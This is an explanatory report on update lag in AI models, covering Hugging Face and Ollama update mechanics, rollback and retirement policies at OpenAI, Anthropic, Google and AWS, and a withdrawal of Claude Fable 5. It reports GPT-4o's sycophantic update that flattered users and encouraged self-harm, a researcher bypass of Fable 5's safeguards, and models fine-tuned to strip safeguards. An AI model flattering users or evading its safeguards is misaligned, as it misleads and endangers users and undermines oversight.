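# Update lag in self-hosted AI models: how fixes reach hosted services and downloaded copies, and how long old versions stay in use

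## Hosted and self-hosted models, and what an update can change

Update lag is the time from the release of a fix or newer version of an AI system until a given user runs it. It depends first on whose computers run the model. A hosted model runs on a provider's machines, and customers reach it through an app or a programming interface (API), so the provider can change it for all of them at once. A self-hosted model runs from downloaded files on the user's or their organisation's own machines, and it doesn't change until somebody there replaces those files.

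Policy writing usually describes this contrast as one between closed and open models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), hosts of closed models can roll out a fix to all users, while developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, cannot guarantee that users will adopt one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point. The Chinese developer Z.AI wrote this guidance with Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety. Both publications are right about the most common cases, but who may download a model doesn't determine who runs it, and the model is only one of several parts that can go out of date.

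### The parts of a working system

An AI model is stored as a set of weights, the numbers it acquires in training that determine how it turns an input into an output. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from August 2025, has 20.9 billion weights, which take up 12.8 gibibytes on disk, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Running a model requires separate serving software, which loads the weights into memory, passes the user's text to the model and sends back the answer. Well-known examples are Ollama, vLLM and llama.cpp. Serving software has its own maintainers, version numbers and security flaws.

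Some safeguards are in the weights, because the developer trained the model to refuse certain requests. Others work from outside while the model runs. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator places before the user's input. Filters check the user's input or the model's output and block or divert what they flag. The operator can also monitor for signs of misuse across a user's requests and close the account.

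A hosted chatbot has all of these, mostly out of users' sight. When someone types a question into Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, the app first supplies a system prompt with current information and some guidance on behaviour. According to Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts*, the company revises this text periodically, and the revisions do not apply to the API. So two customers can use the same weights on the same day under different instructions. Hosted products can also differ in their filters. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that send queries on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It also offered a small group of security defenders Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but behaves differently because some of those safeguards are lifted.

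A model run on a laptop has far less software around it than a hosted one. OpenAI's *How to run gpt-oss locally with Ollama* (2025) gives two set-up steps: installing Ollama and typing one command that downloads the weights. A machine with 16 gigabytes of suitable memory can run gpt-oss-20b, and the chat works offline once the weights are downloaded. Ollama also supplies a chat template, the pattern of markers that separates one speaker's turn from the next.

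OpenAI's filters and monitoring do not come with the download. OpenAI warns that some developers and businesses will need extra safeguards to match the protections in its hosted products. It calls its document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other people will build the systems. An organisation that hosts its own model can add filters, and a developer can publish a filter next to the weights. But Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who has the weights can trivially disable such tools. An organisation that keeps a filter also has to keep it up to date.

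### Three kinds of update

A security fix to serving software changes the program but not the model's weights. It repairs an ordinary software flaw, such as one that might let an attacker crash the program or read data from the machine, and the flaw is present whichever model is loaded. When a laptop runs OpenAI's weights in Ollama, the fix comes from Ollama's maintainers rather than OpenAI, so an owner who follows every OpenAI announcement could still miss it.

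A provider can make a safety change to model behaviour by altering the weights, rewriting the system prompt or changing only the filters. Altering the weights means training the model further or returning to an older version. Casper and colleagues recount that OpenAI returned to an older version in 2025, after outside evaluators found that the April update of its GPT-4o model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Filter changes can loosen or tighten safeguards. On 7 August 2026 Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on Fable 5, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's testing. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5, it used a stricter new classifier, a filter that sorts requests into allowed and suspect, and accepted that it would flag harmless coding requests more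 often.

Much of this has no equivalent for a model running on a laptop. Tse and colleagues write that once weights are public, safety training is the only mitigation that continues to apply. This is slightly too strong, since the same framework notes that add-on filters still prevent accidental misuse where people leave them on, but it does hold for anyone who runs the model without filters. Changes to a provider's filters don't reach these users, who can get safety improvements only as new weights.

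A capability change, such as writing better code or handling longer documents, usually also involves new weights, but changing one line of configuration can be enough. The gpt-oss models take an instruction in the system prompt that sets how long they reason before answering. On the problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, OpenAI measured gpt-oss-20b at 42.1% with reasoning set to low and 92.1% with it set to high, using the same weights. Few new releases improve the score on a single test by that much.

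Such settings can also change without the user having asked. In March and April 2026 users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that the model had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes outside the model:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, to shorten waiting times. It reversed this on 7 April.
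- On 26 March it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, which made the assistant seem forgetful. The fix came on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt limiting the length of answers. A wider set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the line came out on 20 April.

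The weights were unaffected throughout, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) also reported. Users had noticed a real problem but could not tell which layer it came from. For a while Anthropic could not tell either, and its own tests did not at first reproduce the problems. Anyone who tries to infer a model's version from its behaviour has the same difficulty, with less information than Anthropic had.

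Different kinds of update often arrive together. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes a single release on 1 September that brought new models, lower costs and changed safeguards, including roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. On a self-hosted machine, updates can be linked because serving software has to support a model's design before it can run the model. Willison's *OpenAI’s new open weight (Apache 2) models are really good* describes running gpt-oss while support in llama.cpp was still coming. A user who wants new weights may therefore have to update the program first, and that update may also include security fixes.

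### Open weights and self-hosting are different things

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* arranges models on a scale of access, from those that outsiders cannot use, through apps and APIs, to weights that anyone can download. The scale describes only what a developer permits, and many people who use open-weight models never download one. The larger gpt-oss model, gpt-oss-120b, needs about 60 gigabytes of graphics or shared memory, which few personal computers have. Willison ran the smaller model on a Mac and tried the larger one through the APIs of companies that host it.

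The company hosting the large model chose the serving software and the copy of the weights. It can patch or replace either without asking its customers, much as OpenAI can with a closed model. OpenAI published the weights but has no control over what the host does with them.

Closed weights don't guarantee that customers use the newest version. Many providers let API customers pin a version, which means they can keep using it after newer ones come out, until the provider stops serving it. Some closed models also run on customers' premises under contract, so both open and closed models can be either hosted or self-hosted.

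| Weights | Where the model runs | Example | Who decides on new weights | Who decides on new serving software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Provider's computers | Claude through its app or API | The provider; an API customer may be able to pin a version for a time | The provider |
| Closed | User's own computers | A model that a vendor supplies for a company's own servers | The vendor decides what to offer; the company decides when to install it, within the contract | The company or the vendor, depending on the contract |
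| Open | A hosting company's computers | gpt-oss-120b through an API | The hosting company | The hosting company |
| Open | User's own computers | gpt-oss-20b on a laptop | The user | The user |

Whoever hosts a model can therefore fix it for all of their customers at once, but for no one else. The developer of an open-weight model has to persuade each hosting company and each self-hosting user separately to adopt a fix. The developer also cannot take back the old version. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that open weights come with "no undo button".

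Someone who uses a travel company's chatbot also depends on that company for updates, and the company may have pinned a model version and forgotten about it. The user can't choose the version and probably can't find out which one it is.

### Two lags, measured separately

For one user and one component, update lag is a subtraction:

lag = date the user first runs the new version − date of its release

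Update lag excludes the time the maker needed to find and repair the fault. The caching bug in Claude Code lasted 15 days, from 26 March to 10 April, all of which was repair time. The lag began on 10 April, when Anthropic released the repair in version 2.1.101. Although the model is hosted, some lag was possible because people install Claude Code on their own computers. Anyone using an older copy on 11 April still had the bug.

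Update lag often can't be calculated exactly because the machine hasn't been updated yet. If a machine is still running the old version 90 days after a fix came out, its lag is at least 90 days and could turn out to be 100 or 1,000. Statisticians call such an observation censored. An average that includes only users who have updated leaves out the slowest ones, so it underestimates the lag.

A self-hosted system has at least two of these lags, one for the weights and one for the serving software, and neither predicts the other. If a laptop owner installs today's release of Ollama but keeps using the gpt-oss-20b weights from August 2025, the program has every security fix published so far, while the model behaves as it did on release day. If a colleague downloads a brand-new model into a year-old copy of Ollama, the model has the developer's latest safety training, but the program has a year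 of published flaws. A survey that counted both machines as "outdated AI" would be accurate but of little use, because the laptop owner needs at most a different model, while the colleague needs a software patch.

What counts as out of date is less clear for model weights than for serving software. Serving software has numbered releases, and one that closes a security hole is plainly meant to replace the one before it. A newer set of weights might be a corrected edition of the same model, a successor under another name that behaves differently and needs more memory, or a competitor's model. Someone who stays with gpt-oss-20b after a stronger model of similar size appears has not missed a fix in the way that someone with an unpatched server has, and may have tested both and preferred the old one.

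Derivatives, the models people make by further training or compressing someone else's, also complicate the measurement of lag. A derivative does not change when the original does, so its users may be running its newest version even though the original has a newer release. A figure for lag in weights means little without the release it is measured from. For serving software, the version number is usually enough to determine the lag.

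## How an update reaches a user, step by step

Suppose a developer discovers that its model recommends a dangerous dose of a common painkiller, and trains corrected weights. The developer offers the model through its API and has also published it for download, so the fix has to reach users in two ways.

### The hosted route

When a model is hosted, the developer handles the whole update. Engineers first run the corrected model through the tests that the old one passed, since training away one fault can introduce another. They then typically send it a small share of live requests, compare the results with the old version's, and raise the share in steps. If something goes wrong, they send requests back to the old weights, which are still on the provider's machines. OpenAI did much the same with GPT-4o in 2025.

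The last step can be very quick. According to an engineer's blog post, tianpan.co's *The On-Device LLM Problem Nobody Talks About* (2026), every user is on the new version within minutes of the server being updated. The post cites no measurement, but the figure is plausible for customers who haven't pinned the old version, because the provider only has to change what its own machines load. The provider can also replace the prompt template and serving software together with the weights, so customers don't end up with a mismatched set.

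Open-weight developers can also release a model in stages, but only before they publish the weights. Casper and colleagues describe giving people partial access first, so the developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its safeguards or release plans. After publication, downloaded copies don't send requests to the developer, so it can't redirect them to a different version.

### The self-hosted route through Hugging Face

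For people who downloaded the model, the developer uploads the corrected files. Many developers use the Hub, Hugging Face's website where anyone can download models. Each model there has a repository, a folder with a full history of changes. Each saved change is a "commit" with its own 40-character code, and the name "main" points to the latest commit on the main line.

The next step depends on how the user's program fetches the model. Many programs use Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, and give it only the repository's name. They then get the version called "main", which is the default listed in the *Transformers documentation*. Each time the program requests a file, Hugging Face's download library contacts the Hub to check for a newer version, even if it already has the latest, according to *Environment variables*. If the file has changed, the library downloads the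 new version and keeps the old one on disk, according to *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system*.

So a self-hosted model can change without anyone deciding to change it. A programmer who writes the loading line in January and restarts the program in June gets the weights available in June. This is the closest self-hosting comes to the automatic updates of a hosted service, and people who describe downloaded models as frozen can easily overlook it.

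The default still misses some updates. The check happens when the program loads the model, so a server that has been running since January still has January's weights in memory. If the Hub doesn't respond within ten seconds, the library uses the saved files. The check also covers only the repository named in the program. The first example in Hugging Face's *Loading models*, a guide to a recent version of Transformers, loads Meta's Llama-2-7b, a model from 2023. Anyone who copies that line will receive any corrections Meta makes to that repository, but not Llama 3, which is in separate repositories. If our developer publishes the painkiller fix under a new model name, the automatic check won't find it.

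Users can also turn the default off by naming a particular commit instead of "main" or by using offline mode. According to Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache*, a commit's full code always leads to the same files, whereas a branch or tag name is only a pointer that the software looks up. Offline mode stops all contact with the Hub and loads only saved files. Hugging Face suggests it for people with slow networks who don't mind missing the latest version.

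Pinning a model to a specific commit is often good security practice. Hugging Face recommends it for models that come with their own program code, because someone could change the code after the user has checked it. Baseten's *Pinning ML model revisions for compatibility and security* also recommends it when the user is evaluating a model or when an application's security rules require it. But pinning blocks corrective updates as well as malicious ones, so an organisation that pins for safety needs another way to learn about fixes.

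vLLM uses the same download library. llama.cpp now stores its downloads in the same layout, but it may not check for new versions in the same way.

### Ollama tags and saved files

Once a model is on the machine, Ollama runs the saved copy, and the user has to run a separate command, `ollama pull`, to get a newer one. According to a tutorial by the German hosting company centron, Ollama then fetches the current manifest, which lists the pieces that make up the model, and downloads the pieces that differ from the local copy. It's FOSS's *Must Know Ollama Commands for Managing LLMs locally* points out that Ollama has no dedicated command for updating installed models. It suggests repeating the pull from time to time and gives a line of shell script that does this for every model at once.

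An Ollama user has to pull a model again to get an update, although the tag "latest" can suggest that updates are automatic. A name has two parts, the model and a tag, and Ollama uses "latest" if the user leaves out the tag, according to Ollama's *API*. On a laptop, "latest" means whatever version the tag pointed to when the user last pulled it, which may have been a year ago. On Ollama's servers, it means the default version of one named model. In centron's example, `llama3.1:latest` and `llama3.1:8b` are two labels for the same 4.7-gigabyte model. Pulling `llama3.1:latest` will not download Llama 3.2, which has a separate name.

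A pull can also deliver more change than the user expected. In May 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek updated its R1 reasoning model. Ollama described this on the model's page as a "minor version upgrade" and told users with an older version to pull again. Before the update, the tag `deepseek-r1:8b` referred to a model DeepSeek had built on Meta's Llama, as Ollama's *deepseek r1:671b fp16* shows. Willison noticed that within a week the same tag was fetching a model built on Alibaba's Qwen3 instead. Users who didn't pull again kept the Llama-based model under the same tag. Willison recommended using a longer tag that spells out the version and the base model.

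Custom models add another step. Ollama's instructions show how to build one from Llama 3.2 by adding a system prompt that makes it answer as Super Mario. The custom model has its own name and keeps its original base weights. Pulling Llama 3.2 again updates the base model, but the custom model stays the same until the user rebuilds it.

Updates to the Ollama program do not change the models. According to Ollama's help pages, the program downloads its updates automatically on macOS and Windows and applies them when the user clicks to restart, while Linux users have to run the installation script again.

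The simplest case is a file that the user has saved and opens directly. People who run models on laptops often use GGUF files, the format that llama.cpp reads. A GGUF file contains the weights and the information needed to run them, but nothing that contacts the publisher, so a saved copy stays the same when the publisher releases a fix. Many GGUF files are quantised copies, which store the weights with less precision so that they fit on smaller machines. Somebody other than the original developer often makes these copies. When the developer corrects the original, even the quantised copy on the website lacks the correction until its maker converts the model again.

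### Five parts of the lag

The waiting time on the self-hosted route has five parts: publication, conversion, notice, decision and installation. Here is an invented timeline for the painkiller fix, counting from the day the developer first releases it to anyone:

- Publication, 7 days: the developer corrects its hosted model on 1 March and uploads the new weights on 8 March.
- Conversion, 3 days: a volunteer uploads a new quantised copy on 11 March.
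- Notice, 21 days: the user reads about the fix on 1 April.
- Decision, 21 days: the user finishes testing the new version and decides on 22 April to switch.
- Installation, 2 days: the new version goes into service on 24 April.

The total lag is 54 days, and the developer directly controlled only the first seven. The parts of the lag can overlap. If the user had heard about the fix on 8 March, they would still have waited three days for the conversion, but learning about the fix would have added no further delay. Any part can also last indefinitely, for instance if nobody makes a new quantised copy.

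Publishing new weights can take time because the developer can't take them back if they turn out to be bad, so it has good reason to test them for longer than a hosted release. If the developer deals with the painkiller problem by adding a filter to its own service, there are no new weights to publish.

Conversion depends on people who have no obligation to the user. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often go through many stages of modification and redistribution, so conversion can involve several people. If one person trained the model further on medical notes, another merged the result with a second model, and a third compressed it, all three have to redo their work in order. If one of these volunteers has since lost interest, the update goes no further.

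People who host their own model are slow to learn of an update mainly because their old copy keeps answering as before, including the question about painkillers. An API customer, by comparison, gets an error when the provider withdraws an old version. The developer often can't write to people who self-host either, because the Hub does not require sign-in for every request, and there may be no list of who holds a copy.

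The decision can take longest, often for good reasons. According to tianpan.co, two versions may answer most questions alike but differ sharply on unusual ones. An organisation therefore can't establish whether its application still works by trying a few questions. If it has trained the model for its own purposes, it may have to repeat that training. Many organisations do this with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts a larger model. An adapter trained on one version may produce wrong answers on the next without any error message, according to tianpan.co. An adapter for the old `deepseek-r1:8b` wouldn't fit the new one, because the underlying model had changed from Llama to Qwen.

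Hardware can rule out an update. DeepSeek's original release in January 2025 included small models in six sizes, from 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights. The May update came in only two sizes, 8 billion and 671 billion. Someone running the 32-billion model on a good workstation had no new version in that size. They could switch to the much smaller model or find a server large enough for the 671-billion one.

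Other users have reasons to keep the old version whatever the new one is like. A researcher halfway through a study needs the same weights until the end, or the later results won't be comparable with the earlier ones. Some people don't want a fix that strengthens a model's safeguards, because they went looking for a model without them. Casper and colleagues report that there are thousands of open-weight text models that people have trained further specifically to disable their safeguards.

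Installation is usually the shortest step, but large files and maintenance schedules can lengthen it. Downloading only the changed pieces saves little when Ollama stores the weights as one piece of several gigabytes, because retraining changes that piece and the user has to download all of it again. If a machine has no internet connection, somebody has to carry the files to it.

### The share still on the old version

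A single user's lag is measured in days. For a whole population, a more useful measure is the share of people with the old version on release day who are still running it *t* days later. For hosted services, that share drops almost immediately until only customers who have pinned the old version are left, and it reaches zero when the provider withdraws that version. For self-hosted copies, it can fall quickly at first and then hardly at all.

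Take a hypothetical group in which 30% of users update at once, perhaps because their software checks for new files. Another 50% get round to it gradually, so that each day 1% of those still waiting update. The remaining 20% never do. The share on the old version after *t* days is then

share(*t*) = 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.99^*t*

After 90 days, 40% of users are still on the old version, and after a year, 21% are. The median lag is 51 days, meaning half of all users have updated by then. The table compares this mixed group with a uniform group that has the same median. In the uniform group, everyone starts on the old version, and 1.35% of those still using it update each day.

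| Days after release | Mixed group still on old version | Uniform group still on old version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 100% |
| 30 | 57% | 67% |
| 51 | 50% | 50% |
| 90 | 40% | 29% |
| 180 | 28% | 9% |
| 365 | 21% | 0.7% |

The two groups have the same median lag, but after a year the mixed group has about thirty times as many outdated users. Reporting only the median would hide this difference. An average that leaves out people who are still waiting can mislead even more. On day 90, the mean lag among users in the mixed group who had already updated would be 19 days.

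These numbers are invented, but published ones can have the same weakness. According to tianpan.co, half of a typical phone app's users update within a week and 80% within a month. The site gives no source and no figures for the slowest fifth of users, who may matter most when an update fixes a security flaw or dangerous advice.

### Whether better models solve the problem

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states in one sentence that developers of open-weight models cannot guarantee that users will adopt updates. That sentence cites no research, though several around it do, and the passage gives no figure for how many users update.

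A developer that has no control over downloaded copies of its model can't guarantee what happens to them. That would be true whether 95% of users updated within a week or 5% did so within a year, so policy writers should not cite it as evidence that most downloaded models are out of date. Developers don't always have complete control over closed models either. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) points out that they may be unable to withdraw closed models that run on customers' own premises.

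Eiras and colleagues favour open models overall, but they count the inability to roll back or force an update as a real drawback. They suggest that old copies matter less over time, because older and possibly vulnerable models become less attractive for malicious use as better ones appear. The better models they have in mind are mainly closed ones with monitoring and up-to-date safeguards. They support the claim that closed models were more capable, but give no evidence about how attackers responded.

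The argument is weaker for attackers, because the monitoring that makes a new closed model safer also makes it less useful to someone planning to misuse it. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, even though closed image generators are widely available. Attackers may well stop using an old open-weight model in favor of a newer one, but they can remove the newer model's safeguards too.

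The idea works better for hobbyists who enjoy trying each new release, a group Eiras and colleagues weren't writing about. Even hobbyists may keep using an old model after getting a new one. Both Ollama and the Hugging Face library keep old models on disk until the user deletes them, and someone who chats with the newest model may still have a script that calls last year's model.

A business with a working application has less reason to switch to a newer model. Its staff care whether the model still sorts invoices correctly, and a higher score on a mathematics test doesn't justify a month of retesting. Organisations that trained the old model on their own data have to weigh the improvement against repeating that training. People with small machines benefit when the better model comes in a size they can run, as it did for users of DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter model but not for users of the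 32-billion-parameter one. A researcher halfway through a study isn't looking for a better model. Studies of public code have measured how often developers replace one model with another.

If somebody sets up a server for a trial and then forgets about it, nobody compares its model with newer ones, so improvements elsewhere don't reach it.

In the worked example, suppose better models doubled the speed of the gradual updaters in the mixed group, from 1% a day to 2%. The share still on the old version after 90 days would fall from 40% to 28%. The share after a year would fall only from 21% to 20%, because almost everyone still on the old version by then belongs to the group that never updates.

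## Incident records and provider rules for hosted services

A hosted service should have no users who never update. The best-documented test of this came in April 2025, when OpenAI released a faulty version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and rolled it back within a week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) dates each step.

### The GPT-4o rollback

The new version flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI had first tried it on a small group of users, as hosted providers usually do, and those users seemed to like it. The automated tests also looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and the company released it.

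- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began sending out the update. It finished on Friday.
- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of watching usage and reading feedback, OpenAI concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly.
- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.
- **Tuesday 29 April:** Free users had the old version back by morning, and paying users were due to get it later that day, according to a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that The Decoder (2025) reported.

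The faulty version was in full use for about four days. OpenAI spent roughly three of them noticing the problem and choosing a remedy, and one rolling it out. Only that last day counts as update lag, but it is still much longer than the "minutes" that tianpan.co gives for hosted models. OpenAI deliberately went slowly to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

OpenAI's rollback of the GPT‑4o update restored older weights rather than repairing the new ones, so users also lost any improvements in the update. It had combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of the model's memory of past chats. OpenAI was still testing fixes when it published its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

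The fault had also spread the same way as the fix. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and the faulty update reached them within two days. A bad release of a downloadable model would have reached only the people who installed it, and those slow to update would have missed it.

Casper and colleagues compare this rollback with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which was being downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face when their paper appeared in March 2026. They name no fault in gpt-oss-120b that called for a recall, but they are right that OpenAI could not reverse the release.

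If gpt-oss-120b had been just as sycophantic, OpenAI could have published a better system prompt on Sunday night, but every operator would have had to copy it into their own software. Operators could not have gone back to an earlier version on Monday, because this was the model's first release. OpenAI could have removed the files from Hugging Face and asked hosting companies to stop serving the model. Casper and colleagues accept that ending service can make a model much harder to get, but nothing reliably stops people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

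One advantage of self-hosting is that users who dislike a new version can go back to the old one the same afternoon if they have kept the files, whereas ChatGPT's users had to wait for OpenAI to agree that something was wrong.

### What published incidents leave out

The three Claude Code faults of spring 2026 lasted 34, 15 and 4 days before Anthropic reversed them. In these cases and the GPT-4o episode, the company spent most of the time finding out that something was wrong and why. A comparison of hosted and self-hosted systems therefore depends on whether it measures the time taken to find a fault or the time taken to distribute the fix. Central control shortens distribution a great deal, but it helps a company notice faults sooner only by giving it more usage data.

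Four cases are too few to establish how quickly companies typically fix faults in hosted services. The companies wrote these accounts after users had complained in public, and outsiders don't know how many other faults they fixed or left alone in the same months. The missing cases could bias the picture in either direction. Public complaints probably speed up fixes, so faults that drew less attention may last longer. But companies have no reason to publish an account of a filter that an engineer broke and corrected within an hour, so the quickest fixes may also be missing.

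OpenAI admits to a gap of this kind in its own records. It did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and its release notes did not adequately describe what had changed. The company had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT since May 2024, and it promised to explain even subtle updates in future. Without the complaints, outsiders would have had little evidence of a fault, and even less of how long it lasted.

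### Pinned versions and their retirement

ChatGPT's users could not choose which version of GPT-4o they got, but developers who build on the API usually can. OpenAI lets them pin a dated version, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, or use a name that it redirects to different models over time. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, one such name, `chat-latest`, points to the newest model available to ChatGPT's paying users, and OpenAI redirected it again on 24 November 2026. The company recommends its regular models for working products and suggests `chat-latest` for trying out improvements.

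Developers who use a model name that follows ChatGPT's updates get the faulty ones as well as the improvements. In April 2025, anyone who had pinned a 2024 version of GPT-4o received neither the sycophantic update nor the rollback.

Those 2024 versions are still running. OpenAI will shut down the ones dated August and November 2024 on 14 January 2027. A customer who keeps the August version until then will have an update lag of 785 days, counted from the date in the November version's name, even though the model is closed and runs entirely on its developer's computers. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives a much earlier removal date, 17 February 2026, for `chatgpt-4o-latest`, a moving name from the same family.

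How long customers can keep using an old model depends on the provider's retirement rules. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and at least three for specialised variants and image models, while previews may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI reserves the right to retire models faster for safety or legal compliance. It gave three months' notice for the 2024 versions of GPT-4o, which is half the minimum if they count as generally available, and lists no reason next to the shutdown date. Some customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown by arranging dedicated capacity.

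Anthropic's minimum notice period is shorter and has decreased. In its August 2025 *Model Deprecations*, Anthropic promised at least six months' notice, with a footnote. On the current page, *Model deprecations*, it promises 60 days, and it gave between 60 and 62 days' notice for every retirement it announced from December 2025 to November 2026. But the notice period is only the last part of a model's time in service. Anthropic now serves three versions of Claude Fable and says that it will not retire the oldest, Fable 5, before 9 June 2027. A customer who pinned Fable 5 at launch can keep using it for a year without moving to either successor.

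When OpenAI or Anthropic retires a model, requests for it fail, but Google often sends requests for a retired Gemini model to a newer one. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and on 8 October it announced in its release notes that requests for that model now went to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Developers who had specified 3.7 in their programs, presumably to keep the model fixed, were therefore using 3.8 eight weeks after 3.7's release, without having changed their code.

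Google's notice periods vary widely. In 2026 it gave 103 days' notice for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11 days' notice for a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. The most recent examples are in *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* from Releasebot, which collects software companies' announcements. On 2 November Google announced that requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro would go to Gemini 3.8 Flash from 1 December. On 1 December it gave two weeks' notice for Gemini 4 Argon, which had come out in October.

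Many companies buy models through a cloud reseller such as Amazon Bedrock, a service of Amazon's cloud business AWS that sells access to models from many developers. AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets a notice period of six months for most models launched on Bedrock since 7 September 2026 and 45 days for the rest. Bedrock's dates can differ from the developer's own, although it follows OpenAI's terms for GPT-6.1 Sol.

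| Where the customer gets the model | Minimum notice before retirement | What happens to requests afterwards | Recent example |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | 6 months; 3 for specialised and image models; about 2 weeks for previews; less if safety or compliance requires it | They fail | GPT-5: announced 11 June 2026, ends 11 December |
| Anthropic's own platforms | 60 days | They fail | Claude Sonnet 4.5: announced 30 September 2026, ended 30 November |
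| Google's Gemini API | Varies; from none to 103 days in 2026 announcements | They often go to a newer model | Gemini 2.5 Pro: announced 2 November 2026, redirected from 1 December |
| AWS's Bedrock | 6 months or 45 days, depending on the model | They fail, unless the customer has a private arrangement | GPT-6.1 Sol: OpenAI's terms apply |

Both ways of ending a version have drawbacks. A failed request is obvious, but it can break a working product that day. Redirection ends the lag for everyone at once, but customers may not notice that the model has changed, and their products can still break. According to Releasebot, the move from Gemini 2.5 Pro changed how programs call the model, including by removing some settings. It also moved customers from Google's Pro line to its Flash line, which a team that chose the older model after careful testing might not have wanted.

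The warning may not reach the right person. Anthropic emails customers actively using a model through its own API, but tells those on cloud platforms to check the dates themselves. If the developer who chose the version has left the company, the company might not know about the problem until the failure occurs.

Pinning still obstructs safety fixes much less than self-hosting does. A pinned model's weights stay the same, but the provider controls the filters, monitoring and serving software around them. When Anthropic added a stricter classifier to Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, it kept the model's name, so customers who had requested that exact model also got the new filter and could not decline it. Pinned customers miss fixes that come as new weights, but only until the provider retires the old ones. OpenAI's safety exception lets it retire an old version ahead of schedule if that version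 proves dangerous.

### One model in several products

A closed model can be retired from one product while it is still available in another. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) set 31 July 2026 as the date for removing Gemini 2.5 Pro from Copilot, a programming assistant that offers models from several companies. Google's own API served the model for another four months. Google Cloud said in May that it would not retire the model from its cloud platform for businesses before 16 October.

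GitHub suggested Gemini 3.1 Pro as the replacement, while Google's API redirected users to Gemini 3.8 Flash. At companies using Copilot, an administrator may need to allow the new model before staff can switch.

Providers can also postpone retirement dates. In September 2026, Google Cloud moved the retirement of an image model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, from October 2026 to March 2027, according to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Customers who had hurried to meet the first deadline could have taken five more months. After a few such postponements, a team might start leaving migration until the last minute.

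Fixes can differ between products in the same way. Anthropic's revisions to the Claude app's system prompt don't reach developers who call the same model through the API. Those developers have to learn about the problem and then write similar instructions themselves.

Researchers often test models through the API because it is easier to automate. Their results may not apply to the app, which may already have a fix, and a fix announced for the app may never reach the API. A claim that a provider has patched a problem can be assumed to cover only one product until someone checks the others.

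### Withdrawal of a model worldwide

Central control also lets a provider, or a government acting through one, withdraw a model from all users. This happened in June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer.

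Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter, so Anthropic is not the only source for the main facts. The order's exact terms are harder to check, because the government had not published it when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* appeared.

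Anthropic withdrew the models less than seven hours after the letter arrived, judging by the timestamp on ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). In its statement, Anthropic said Fable 5 had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people. No developer could withdraw an open-weight model in this way after release, even under a court order.

The shutdown was also much broader than the order required. The order applied to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so Americans lost access too. Customers who had pinned a model version were not protected. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so customers could switch to one of them if their software allowed it.

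The government had acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in minimizing the problem, called the bypass minor and said that several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. If it was right, the withdrawal removed little danger, because anyone could get the same help from other models.

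Anthropic trained the new classifier while the models were offline and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products the next day, 19 days after the shutdown, with the fix in place for everyone who regained access.

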